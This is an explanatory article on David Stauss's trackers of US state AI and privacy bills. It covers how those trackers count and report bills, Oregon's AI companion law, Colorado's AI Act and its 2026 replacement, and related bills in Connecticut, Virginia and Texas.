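# David Stauss and the Byte Back trackers of US state AI and privacy legislation

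## Who David Stauss is and how his bill trackers work

David Stauss is a Denver lawyer who advises businesses on state laws about personal data and artificial intelligence. Since 2020 he and his colleagues have also kept trackers of proposed laws on these subjects, which are regularly updated lists and posts that show where each bill stands. The first trackers appeared on Byte Back, the data privacy blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell. In July 2025 Stauss moved to Troutman Pepper Locke, whose blog now runs a similar weekly series.

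Businesses read such trackers because each state writes its own rules, and a company with customers in thirty states may have to follow thirty sets of rules. Ghillaine Reid, a partner at Stauss's present firm, said on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026) that federal AI regulation had largely stalled and that states were moving faster than most companies realized. Two bills on the same subject can also cover different companies. Her colleague Matt Berns gave the example of bills against using shoppers' personal data to set grocery prices. Maryland's bill covered food retailers and delivery services, while New Jersey's covered food and household products no matter who sold them. A hardware store that sells cleaning products could probably ignore the Maryland bill but not the New Jersey one.

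### Career and work on legislation

Stauss studied at Rutgers Law School and clerked for Justice James Zazzali of the New Jersey Supreme Court, according to his biography at Troutman Pepper Locke. He was at the firm Ballard Spahr when Husch Blackwell (2019) announced on February 18, 2019, that he would join its Denver office as a partner, co-lead its data security and privacy team, and represent manufacturers and technology companies in commercial and product liability cases. In Law Week Colorado's *Cybersecurity Expert Joins Husch Blackwell*, he described the move as a chance to take a regional practice national, "given what's happening with privacy law in the country." California had passed its broad privacy statute the year before. He stayed at Husch Blackwell until the summer of 2025, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) announced his arrival on July 31.

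He has also helped make some of the law he writes about. In 2018 he helped draft Colorado's data breach and information security legislation as an outside expert for the state attorney general's office. In 2022 and 2023 he sat on the work groups for the Connecticut Data Privacy Act and for later amendments on children's privacy, advising the sponsors. In 2024 he was a member of a multistate work group on AI regulation whose discussions led to Colorado's AI Act. This information comes from his employers' announcements, which don't detail the provisions he worked on, so it is hard to judge how much influence he had.

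### What a reader needs to know about state bills

A lawmaker files a bill in one house of the legislature, and it goes to a committee. The committee can hold a hearing, amend the text and vote the bill out, or it can do nothing and let the bill die. A bill that gets out goes to a vote of the whole house. If it passes, it crosses chambers, which means that it moves to the other house and goes through committee and floor votes again there. When the second house changes the text, the first has to vote once more to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. Washington's chatbot bill had reached that point in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) for March 9: the Senate had passed an amended version by 43 votes to 5, and the House still had to agree. (Nebraska has only one house and no crossing.)

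The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or, in many states, let it become law unsigned. Legislators can try to override a veto. A Vermont consumer privacy bill failed in 2024 because the Senate refused to override the governor's veto.

A bill's progress depends on the legislative calendar as well as on votes. Virginia's 2025 session lasted about six and a half weeks, while California's 2026 session ran until the end of August, and bills there had to pass their first chamber by May 29. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only every other year. Some states carry unfinished bills over, so a bill that stalls in March may be taken up again the next January. In New York, a bill can reach the governor months after it passes. The legislature passed one on automated decisions by state agencies in June 2024, and the governor received it only in December.

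Some legal terms also recur. A consumer data privacy law gives a state's residents rights over personal data that businesses hold, such as seeing the data, deleting it and opting out of certain uses. The California Consumer Privacy Act, or CCPA, was the early model, and Byte Back's early posts called the bills that followed "CCPA-like." AI bills often divide duties between the developer, the business that builds or substantially modifies a system, and the deployer, the business that uses it, such as an employer that buys software to sort job applications. Many of the broader AI bills apply only to consequential decisions, which significantly affect a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, health care, insurance or education, or the terms on which the person gets them. Rejecting a job applicant would normally count as a consequential decision, unlike recommending a film.

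### The Byte Back privacy tracker

In January 2025 Byte Back (2025) announced a sixth year of tracking state privacy bills and a fifth year of weekly updates, so the tracking began in 2020 and the updates in 2021. In May 2026 Stauss said that his practice had tracked privacy bills for seven years, which is consistent with the 2020 start, and that it had added AI bills about three years earlier.

The best-known part of the early tracker was a map. Byte Back's *2021 state privacy law tracker released* (2021) introduced it that February, when lawmakers in sixteen states had proposed CCPA-like bills and following them all had become, in the blog's words, "nearly impossible." The map marked the states with active bills, gave each bill's status, and linked to its text and the blog's analysis. Developments came almost daily, so the map was soon not enough, and the Byte Back team also began writing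 summaries, which became the weekly series. The team chose a weekend for the first summary because legislatures are quiet then.

By 2025 the privacy updates covered consumer data, children's data, biometric data, consumer health data and data brokers (companies that trade in personal data). The team had merged several charts into one that showed each bill's category, links, status, last action and hearing dates. The first post of that year listed 23 bills. A week later Byte Back (2025) listed 68 in sixteen states, not including more than 140 AI bills on a separate list.

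The written commentary helped readers judge which bills were serious, which a chart cannot show. Readers of the first 2025 post learned that a version of Oklahoma's bill had come back in every year of the tracker, and that some form of New York's "right to know" bill had appeared in every session since 2015. Without that history, a reader might have taken the introduction of either bill too seriously.

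California needed separate treatment because its legislature stays in session after most others have adjourned. In 2024, lawmakers returned from summer recess on August 5 and had until August 31 to finish. The Byte Back team was following fourteen privacy and AI bills, one of them already signed, and published weekly updates on the other thirteen. All thirteen had passed their first chamber by the May deadline, so readers had a short list of bills with a real chance of passing, which was easier to use than a national chart in January.

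### The newsletter Byte Back AI

Listings on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' articles, show that Husch Blackwell had published occasional updates on AI legislation under its own name by March 2024. The weekly version began on December 23, 2024 as a separate newsletter. The first edition of Byte Back AI (2024) had four parts: news of bills and regulations, a link to a bill chart, summaries of hearings, and a special feature, which was a table comparing two sets of proposed California rules on automated decisions. The newsletter added a section on "three things to know this week" in February 2025. Besides Stauss, its contributors include Fred Sager, under whose name the archive lists some editions, and Carol Barrera, whom the first edition credits with the comparison table.

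The hearing summaries added the most to what a chart can show. The first edition covered a Colorado task force meeting where a technology trade association and a civil liberties group both criticized the state's AI law. It listed the changes they proposed and the objections task force members raised. No bill had moved, so a chart's status column would not have recorded any of this.

The first two editions of the newsletter were free. From January 6, 2025, only paying subscribers could read it, with prices starting at $50 a month. The privacy updates stayed free on the blog.

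The AI list grew from over 100 bills in mid-January to over 300 in more than forty states by February 17. Later in the year, Byte Back AI's *State AI Bill and Regulatory Tracking Plus Much More* (2025) put the number of bills introduced at over 400. The last edition in Stauss's own archive is dated July 21, 2025, ten days before his new firm announced his arrival.

Husch Blackwell has continued Byte Back without him. The blog's 2026 topic index includes newer posts on subjects such as Colorado's replacement AI law and a Utah digital identity bill. The index carries the firm's name and lists no editor.

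### The Troutman series

Troutman Pepper Locke publishes the weekly posts for free under the firm's name, with no individual author. Stauss said on the podcast that "we" track the bills every week, and Berns thanked "Dave and his team" for the work. These remarks are good evidence that Stauss leads the tracking, but they don't show that he wrote any particular sentence in the posts.

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) for March 2 is typical. It opens with a summary of the week, then covers the bills by category: high-risk systems and consequential decisions, chatbots, pricing, disclosures, provenance, employment, health, legal personhood for AI, "AI bills of rights," and frontier models (the most powerful general systems). Later posts keep a category even when nothing has happened in it, which is dull to read but helps readers tell a quiet week from an oversight.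 When legislative sessions wound down in May, the team combined the privacy and AI posts.

The 2026 AI posts have a deliberately narrow scope. They cover bills that can directly or indirectly affect private-sector developers and deployers, and they leave out bills on:

- government use of AI
- insurance
- work groups
- education
- legal settings
- name, image and likeness
- deepfakes
- child sexual abuse material and other sexual material
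- election interference

Stauss explained on the podcast that his team had cut the list down to what he thought companies needed to be thinking about.

The 2025 newsletter had no such limits. Its first edition covered a New York bill on state agencies' use of automated decisions, an Illinois bill on health insurance, an Arkansas bill on election deepfakes and a Missouri bill on property assessments. In April 2025 Byte Back AI ran a free article on a new Kentucky law, of a kind the 2026 posts would leave out, and described it as perhaps the most far-reaching in the nation on a state's own use of AI.

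### What the totals count

The yearly totals are therefore not directly comparable. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) reported 300 AI bills as of February 1, 2026, and by May Stauss put the total at about 500. The 2026 count leaves out whole categories that the 2025 count included, so growth on a constant definition was probably larger than the rise from "over 400" in 2025 suggests. On the other hand, the February count overstates new activity, because about 130 of the 300 bills had carried over from 2025, and some 60 of the 300 were neither new nor had moved that year.

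Totals for single topics are also less reliable than they look. The same post listed 62 pricing bills, 51 chatbot bills and 22 health bills, with a warning that the chatbot figure was too low. When a bill covers several subjects, the team files it elsewhere, as it did with Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which also regulates chatbots.

Other organizations use different criteria for which bills to count. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, counted 210 bills in 42 states for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data policy. They too looked for bills that could affect private companies, and they excluded bills on elections, public education and criminal statutes, as well as bills that mention AI only in passing. Unlike Stauss's 2026 team, they included bills on government agencies if the bills were likely to bind private vendors. About 30 percent of the 210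 bills concerned government use, and excluding those leaves roughly 147. They also noted that other trackers had estimated more than 1,000 AI bills for the same year.

MultiState, a government relations firm, publishes its own running updates. Its *Weekly Updates* for September 4, 2026 counted 96 AI-related bills in California's session, fewer than half of which passed both chambers.

| Count | Bills | Scope |
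|---|---|---|
| Byte Back AI, 2025 | over 400 | Broad: included government use, elections, deepfakes and insurance |
| Gluck and colleagues, October 2025 | 210 in 42 states | Effects on private companies, including some government-use bills |
| Troutman Pepper Locke, February 1, 2026 | 300 | Private-sector developers and deployers only; about 130 carried over |
| Stauss on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast, May 2026 | about 500 | The same narrowed scope, later in the session |
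| MultiState, September 2026 | 96 | AI-related bills in California only |

Defensible counts of AI bills for 2025 ranged from about 150 to over 1,000. A tracker's total means little without its date and its list of exclusions.

### One bill from post to post

The weekly method catches bills such as Oregon's SB 1546, a 2026 bill on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friendship or romance with the user. The bill requires operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and it adds protections for minors.

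By the March 2 post, the bill had passed the Senate, and a House committee had amended it and sent it on. The post advised readers to watch the bill closely because it contained a private right of action with statutory damages, which meant that individuals could sue an operator themselves and recover a fixed sum without proving a loss of that size. The post did not describe the amendment, but the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* explains that the committee changed the required contents of the suicide and self-harm protocol.

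The House then approved the bill on March 4, as lawmakers announced in the Oregon Legislature's *Legislature Acts on Mounting Concerns Over AI and Youth Mental Health* (2026). The Senate gave final approval the next day by 28 votes to 2, according to *State of the states*, a bulletin from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Anyone relying on the weekly posts saw the bill in committee one Monday and passed by the legislature the next.

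The March 9 post opened with the Oregon bill's passage and announced a longer article for that day. In that article, *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*, Nalaschi, Stauss and Pinto (2026) examined whether the bill might cover ordinary customer service chatbots. The bill defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalize its replies, asking unprompted questions on emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on matters personal to the user.

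The authors pointed out that a shop's chatbot may well remember returning customers, and that the bill does not define "emotional" or "personal," so it is unclear whether applying for a loan is an emotional topic. The bill exempts customer service software only if it operates "solely" for that purpose, and a plaintiff could dispute whether a chatbot meets that condition. Damages are at least $1,000 for each violation, and the text leaves unclear whether one conversation can contain several.

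This piece is useful, but it probably gives too little weight to the opening words of the definition. A bot that sells shoes is not obviously designed to simulate companionship, even if it remembers a customer's size. The piece's answer is that a plaintiff may only need a claim good enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, after which many companies would rather settle. That is plausible as a prediction about litigation, but it is a weaker argument about what the law means.

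Governor Tina Kotek had thirty weekdays to act on the bill. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) for April 6 reported that she had signed it the week before. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### How far to rely on the trackers

The trackers' main strength is continuity. Mostly the same people have read these bills every week for years, so they recognize a refiled bill and know which deadlines it must meet to survive. Berns said he did not know how he would keep up with the bills without the weekly updates. He is a colleague and was speaking on the firm's own podcast, but the Oregon posts support his point. They drew attention to the lawsuit provision before the House had voted, when a company could still have written to a legislator.

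Like any fast publication, the trackers can contain errors and go out of date. The eighteenth update of 2026, on LexBlog (2026), lists both a New Jersey bill on automated decisions and a New York bill on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals as S 4279. Earlier posts listed the New York bill as S 7263, so its later number is almost certainly a mistake. Every post carries a warning that its contents are time-sensitive, and for anyone with money at stake, it is safer to check the legislature's own site.

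Access is a bigger problem for researchers. Most of the 2025 newsletter, including the hearing summaries, is available only to subscribers. Other readers get mainly a one-paragraph description of each edition, so they can see little of Stauss's AI tracking from 2025, when its scope was widest.

Stauss advises companies, and the Troutman posts are labeled "Attorney Advertising." This affects which bills he tracks. The 2026 exclusions, for example, leave out bills on how a state may use AI on its own residents. It also affects his analysis. The Oregon article fairly reports the sponsors' evidence on teenagers and suicide, and notes that nobody testified publicly against the bill. But its advice is all about avoiding liability, and it refers to plaintiffs who might "extort a settlement," a verb that a lawyer for an injured user would not have chosen.

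Finally, Stauss has sometimes reported on the work of people he had advised or served with. The first edition of Byte Back AI described the multistate AI work group, its leader (Connecticut senator James Maroney) and an open letter that more than sixty of its members had signed, but didn't mention that Stauss was a member himself. His employers have advertised these roles, so they were not secret, and they presumably help him understand what drafters meant. The risk of bias is greatest when he judges whether these people's bills are well made or likely to spread. It is much smaller when he reports that a bill has passed a committee, because anyone can check that.

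## Colorado's AI Act, from drafting to replacement

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 grew out of the multistate work group Stauss belonged to. It was the first state law to place broad duties on businesses that build or use AI for important decisions about people, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which requires much less of businesses.

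### A draft for two states

In the summer of 2023, a bipartisan group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states began meeting to learn about AI and coordinate their bills. Connecticut state senator James Maroney led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum facilitated it. The group met seven times and heard from experts in many fields, according to an article Byte Back published in May 2024, when Stauss was still at Husch Blackwell.

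Maroney and Senator Robert Rodriguez of Colorado then coordinated their drafting, and a first version went out to interested groups before either state's 2024 session opened. Maroney filed his bill in early February and revised it several times. Rodriguez filed SB 24-205 on April 10. It largely followed the Connecticut text as it then stood but added some provisions, such as one letting the attorney general write rules. Connecticut's bill stalled after its governor threatened a veto, but Colorado's passed on May 8, the last day of the session.

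Critics called the process rushed. Lawmakers had allowed for that by setting a distant effective date, February 1, 2026, and passing a separate bill that created a work group to keep studying the Act. Byte Back pointed out that California had done much the same with its privacy statute, which legislators amended several times before it took effect.

### What the 2024 Act required

Most of the Act applied only to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. The phrase "substantial factor" matters because people often use software to help them make decisions. If a program ranks job applicants and a manager interviews only the top ten, the manager decides, but the ranking is plausibly a substantial factor. The Act covered decisions on education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services,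 health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Before passage, lawmakers dropped criminal justice remedies and essential goods from the list and removed a section on general-purpose AI models.

Byte Back called the bill anti-discrimination legislation "at its core," and the bill's main duty supports that description. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers, but only from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system that was equally inaccurate for everyone would not have put them in breach of that duty. A broader provision required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with any kind of AI system, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

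"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, so the Act included a rebuttable presumption that a business had used reasonable care if it met the Act's specific requirements. The attorney general would have to show otherwise.

For an employer that bought software to screen applicants, those requirements would have worked as follows:

- The developer gives the employer documents on the software's foreseeable and harmful uses, training data, limitations and intended outputs, and on how it tested for and reduced discrimination.
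- The employer sets up a risk management program and completes an impact assessment, for which the developer has to supply the necessary information.
- Both publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they manage the risk of discrimination.
- The employer tells applicants that it uses the system, and for what purpose.
- A rejected applicant receives information about the decision and can appeal it, to a human reviewer if that is technically feasible.
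- If either business discovers that the software has discriminated, it has ninety days to notify the attorney general.

Some small deployers did not need the risk program, the impact assessment or the published summary.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A business had an affirmative defense, meaning it could defeat a claim by proving that it had found and cured the violation itself and had otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

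Byte Back presented the presumption, the defense, the bar on private lawsuits and the removal of the section on general-purpose models as the drafters' attempts to protect consumers without discouraging innovation. It left open whether they had found the right balance. Some advocates were already arguing that the bill went too far, and others that it did not go far enough.

### Two years of attempts to change it

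Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but expressed reservations. Stauss described the reaction to the bill in August 2025, and his firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, reproduced his account in *Colorado Special Session to Consider Amendments to Landmark AI Law* (2025). He said that the main criticism when the bill passed was that it was "incredibly business-friendly," but that almost immediately afterwards startups and venture capital investors argued it would hurt innovation. He dated the passage to March rather than May, and Byte Back's article shows that people were making both complaints before the governor signed. But his main point, that business opposition became prominent only after passage, fits what followed.

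According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser both urged lawmakers to amend the Act. The first major attempt was SB 25-318, introduced late in the 2025 session. On April 29, Stauss's newsletter, Byte Back AI, sent subscribers a full markup of the Act showing the bill's changes, followed by an analysis the next day. The legislature adjourned in May without passing the bill.

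Polis then called a special session for August 2025 and asked for changes that would reduce the Act's cost to the state and the economy. Legislators again failed to agree on substantive changes and only delayed the effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The IAPP's Duball reported in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that the governor then replaced the existing task force with his own working group.

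In January 2026, when the Act was still due to take effect in June, Stauss and Rodriguez discussed it on Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), a podcast from Stauss's firm. Rodriguez described how Colorado's work on consumer privacy had prepared the state to regulate AI, and outlined the Act's origins, goals and main provisions. Four months later he was the lead Senate sponsor of the bill that replaced the Act.

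The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, is dated March 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 Act in court over its language on algorithmic discrimination, and the US Department of Justice later joined the suit. The case had already blocked enforcement when Polis signed the Act's replacement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

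### SB 26-189

The replacement went through the legislature in less than two weeks. Law firms give different dates for its passage. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), for example, has the legislature passing it on May 9. The official history, in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), explains the difference:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
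|---|---|
| May 1 | Introduced in the Senate |
| May 7 | Senate passes it, 34 to 1 |
| May 8 | House amends it |
| May 9 | House passes it, 57 to 6 |
| May 12 | Senate accepts the House's changes and passes it again, 34 to 1 |
| May 14 | Governor signs it |

May 9 is therefore the date of the House vote, and the legislature finished with the bill on May 12.

The next table compares Byte Back's summary of the 2024 Act with the signed text of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

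| Subject | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, testing, steps against discrimination, material for impact assessments | Uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions for use and human review, notice of updates |
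| Deployer's internal duties | Risk management program and impact assessment | Neither; must keep compliance records for three years |
| Published summaries of systems | Developers and deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within ninety days | None |
| Notice before a decision | The system's purpose and the nature of the decision | That the deployer uses ADMT, and how to learn more |
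| After an adverse decision | Information about the decision; appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Within thirty days, a plain description of the decision and of the ADMT's role; on request, a way to obtain and correct personal data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | None |
| Curing violations | Defense for businesses that cure them and follow a recognized framework | Sixty days to cure, where the attorney general thinks a cure possible, until 2030 |
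| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Mandatory on consumer rights and on disclosures after adverse decisions |

Stauss told Duball that the new law "removes many of the hallmarks" of the old one and offers "limited rights in narrow circumstances." The text supports him, since rights to correction and review arise only after an adverse outcome, and only if the technology materially influenced the decision. A consumer can correct a wrong income figure but not the score the software calculated from it. Stauss gave a webinar on the law four days after the signing. Its unsigned announcement, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced* (2026), called the new regime more business-friendly but said it added to the complexity of state AI regulation.

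The list of covered decisions also no longer includes legal services, and housing now means the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado. Health care is still on the list, but Colorado hospitals and doctors subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt except as employers. The 2024 bill, as Byte Back noted, did not exempt any type of organization outright.

The new law is wider or stricter than the 2024 Act in a few respects. The 2024 Act covered systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output, while ADMT includes any technology that computes a score or recommendation from personal data and helps someone decide, so a simple formula could qualify. The new law also has no general exception for small businesses.

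The new law also sets rules for lawsuits under existing discrimination law. If a biased hiring tool leads to such a suit, the law divides fault between the developer and the employer according to each one's responsibility for the discrimination. A contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is generally void, so a software company can't use its standard terms to pass that cost to its customers.

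### The arguments for cutting the Act back and for keeping it

Lisa Frizell, the Senate minority leader, told CBS News that the 2024 Act would discourage technology businesses from coming to the state and "actually ran some off" (*Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*). The better argument is that discrimination was already illegal, and the Act made businesses pay for assessments, programs and reports whether or not their software had harmed anyone. This applied to companies that had only bought the software as well as those that built it.

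Defenders of the Act could answer that it had made many concessions to business, including the presumption, the defense and the exception for small deployers. But that exception would not have helped a startup that sells hiring software, because it covered deployers, not developers. The claim that the Act drove companies away is also hard to test. The Act never took effect, so any company that left because of it did so based on what it expected the Act to cost.

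Consumer advocates had a strong argument that rejected applicants can't tell from their own rejections whether software turns down older people more often. Finding that pattern requires the results for thousands of applicants. The 2024 Act would have required the businesses with that information to look for the problem and report it, but SB 26-189 does not. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, emphasized how much the new bill repealed. Rodriguez himself told Colorado Public Radio that the new bill was not as comprehensive and that he was not happy with that.

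Supporters of the compromise can reply that discrimination remains illegal, that people will learn when software has contributed to a decision against them, and that a law in force is better than a stronger one that keeps being postponed. Civil rights groups joined business and technology associations in backing the bill after six months of private negotiations, according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. A coalition of labor and progressive groups said it was "cautiously optimistic" in Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*.

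The political part of that reply is persuasive, given two failed attempts at amendment and a lawsuit, but it does not solve the problem of evidence. The remaining remedies mostly help people who already suspect discrimination and can afford to pursue a claim, or whose cases the attorney general takes up. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the new law's first year, assuming the work would require less than half of one full-time employee.

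### The attorney general's rules

Stauss told Duball that the rules on "materially influences" would help determine the law's reach. Under the statute, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general may define the term further, and his office proposed two versions in draft rules released on August 11, 2026.

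Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis unless it was a substantial factor in the outcome. Byte Back, which Stauss had left by then, judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for businesses to stay outside the law.

The attorney general's office had promised a revised draft by September 23 and released it on October 6. The draft adopted Standard 2, which largely restores the 2024 Act's "substantial factor" test. Legislators had just removed that test from the statute.

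The revised draft also contains a presumption that worries businesses. If a loan officer sees a poor score from the software, reads the application and refuses the loan, the rules would presume that the score materially influenced the refusal. The presumption would apply because the score concerned the applicant, the officer reviewed it and the refusal was consistent with it. The lender could rebut it, for instance by showing that the officer had independently reviewed substantial other information.

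Crenshaw (2026) objected to the presumption on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He argued that it confuses correlation with causation, because a careful officer and an accurate program will often agree. That is a fair point about a single case, but the lender knows how its officer reached the decision and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the lender produce the evidence.

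Crenshaw is less convincing on human review. He wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand that output. The August draft went further and barred reviewers from using ADMT in the review.

Business groups also wanted more time. Weiser's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind the office, and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. At the public hearing on October 26, consumer groups objected that the draft rules were too weak. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility."

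The statute sets a deadline of January 1, 2027 for the mandatory rules, about nine weeks after the hearing. The law's main duties apply from that day even if the rules are late. In a November 20 article in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave January 1 as the date compliance begins.

xAI's lawsuit may delay enforcement. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that the court's stay on enforcement covers SB 26-189 as well as the 2024 Act. xAI has 28 days after the rules become final to ask for a preliminary injunction, and the stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the rules became final on December 31 and xAI used all 28 days, the stay would last until at least February 11, 2027, and probably longer, since the court would need time to decide.

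## Similar bills in other states and federal attempts to override them

Colorado was the only state to enact the broad kind of AI law that its legislators had drafted alongside Connecticut's. Connecticut passed a different kind of law on its third attempt. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill close to Colorado's, and Texas passed an act that kept little of its first draft. From 2025, Republicans in Congress and then the White House tried to limit how states could regulate AI.

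### Connecticut

Like Colorado's Act, Connecticut's first bill, SB 2 of 2024, centered on a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, backed by documentation and impact assessments. The Senate passed it that April. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, thought it was too early to regulate and feared that the bill would discourage innovation. He threatened a veto, and the House never voted on the bill.

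Senator James Maroney brought back a narrower SB 2 in 2025. The Senate passed it in May, but Lamont still objected and the House did not pass it. Stauss's newsletter, Byte Back AI, summarized the Senate debate for subscribers and made the bill its special feature that week. Stauss had worked with Maroney, so he knew the bill's history unusually well but was not impartial.

Lamont signed a third bill, SB 5, on May 29, 2026. The 74-page bill covers subjects from chatbots to AI subscriptions, but Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explained in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* that it regulates important decisions about people only in employment. An employer must tell applicants beforehand if software will be a substantial factor in the decision. The employer must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons, the software's role, and the type and source of the data, and let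 them examine and correct their personal data. The bill doesn't give applicants a right of appeal or require employers to have impact assessments or risk programs. These duties apply to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and businesses get sixty days to cure a violation.

Connecticut's law covers a wide range of software because a "substantial factor" includes anything that assists in an employment decision and could change its outcome. That would cover most programs that rank applicants. Colorado's draft rules use the same phrase to exempt businesses from its law. Connecticut employers must also tell applicants about a right to opt out of profiling under the state's privacy law, although that right does not apply to employment.

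SB 5 brings automated hiring under Connecticut's existing employment discrimination law and never mentions "algorithmic discrimination," the term that had prompted a lawsuit in Colorado. An employer whose software discriminates can still be liable, but no longer has to check for discrimination in advance. Colorado had made the same change two weeks earlier.

### Virginia

Virginia's HB 2094 got further than either version of SB 2. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed it in February 2025. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to implement a risk management program, complete impact assessments, explain adverse decisions, and allow appeals.

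Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. He argued in his veto message that the bill would lead the state to lose jobs and investment, that its rigid framework could not keep up with a fast-changing industry, and that it would be hardest on small firms without large legal departments. He added that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use protected consumers.

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, the bill's sponsor, had limited its scope and enforcement, which weakens the complaint about rigidity. The bill covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions or to be a substantial factor in them, so a general chatbot that a manager consulted would probably have fallen outside it. Only the attorney general could have sued, and businesses would first have had a chance to fix violations. The limits don't weaken the complaint about small firms,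 since a startup selling hiring software would still have had to document and test it. In Virginia, as in Colorado, a rejected applicant can rarely see the pattern that would prove discrimination, which weakens Youngkin's point about existing law.

On the day of the veto, Kentucky's governor signed a law on the state government's own use of AI. Byte Back AI noted in April that the bill borrowed concepts from Colorado's Act and that Republicans had led it in a year when their party was pushing to deregulate AI. The party mainly opposed duties on private companies.

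### Texas

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced the first draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, HB 1709, in December 2024. Fortune (2025) compared it to Colorado's Act and quoted Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, who called it "state-level overreach." She argued that discrimination law already applied to AI and that any broad new measures should come from the federal government.

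Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

| Subject | HB 1709 | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Impact assessments | Required for high-risk systems | None |
| Developer's reports to deployers | Required | None |
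| Telling people about AI | Businesses using high-risk systems | State agencies and health care providers |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Allowed in limited cases | None |
| Sandbox for testing products under lighter rules | Yes | Yes |

The enacted law, HB 149, depends on intent. Suppose an employer buys screening software that rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones, and nobody at the company wanted or noticed this. Under HB 1709, the employer's failure to assess the software could itself have been a violation. Under HB 149, the attorney general has to show that someone developed or deployed the software in order to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that. The bans on AI that encourages self-harm, violence or crime also require intent.

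Companies rarely write down that they intend to discriminate, so this part of the law will probably apply to few cases. Other discrimination laws still apply, and some cover unintended effects. HB 149 also lets the attorney general, after a complaint, demand a description of a system's purpose, training data and performance measures, which an ordinary applicant could not get. That may be its most useful provision for consumers.

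Byte Back AI covered the bill in a special feature in April and an article on its passage through the House. The article's headline misnumbered the bill as SB 149. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan later grouped the Texas law with basic "transparency and accountability laws" in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. That label overstates what the law requires, since few of its disclosure duties fall on private businesses.

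### From broad laws to narrow ones

These three histories suggest that states gave up on broad regulation and turned to particular products and industries. The yearly reviews mostly support this. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that bills covering many uses of AI at once were somewhat rare in 2025 and rarer still in early 2026. Chatbots, pricing algorithms, automated decisions, generative AI and frontier models were each the subject of pending bills in at least a dozen states.

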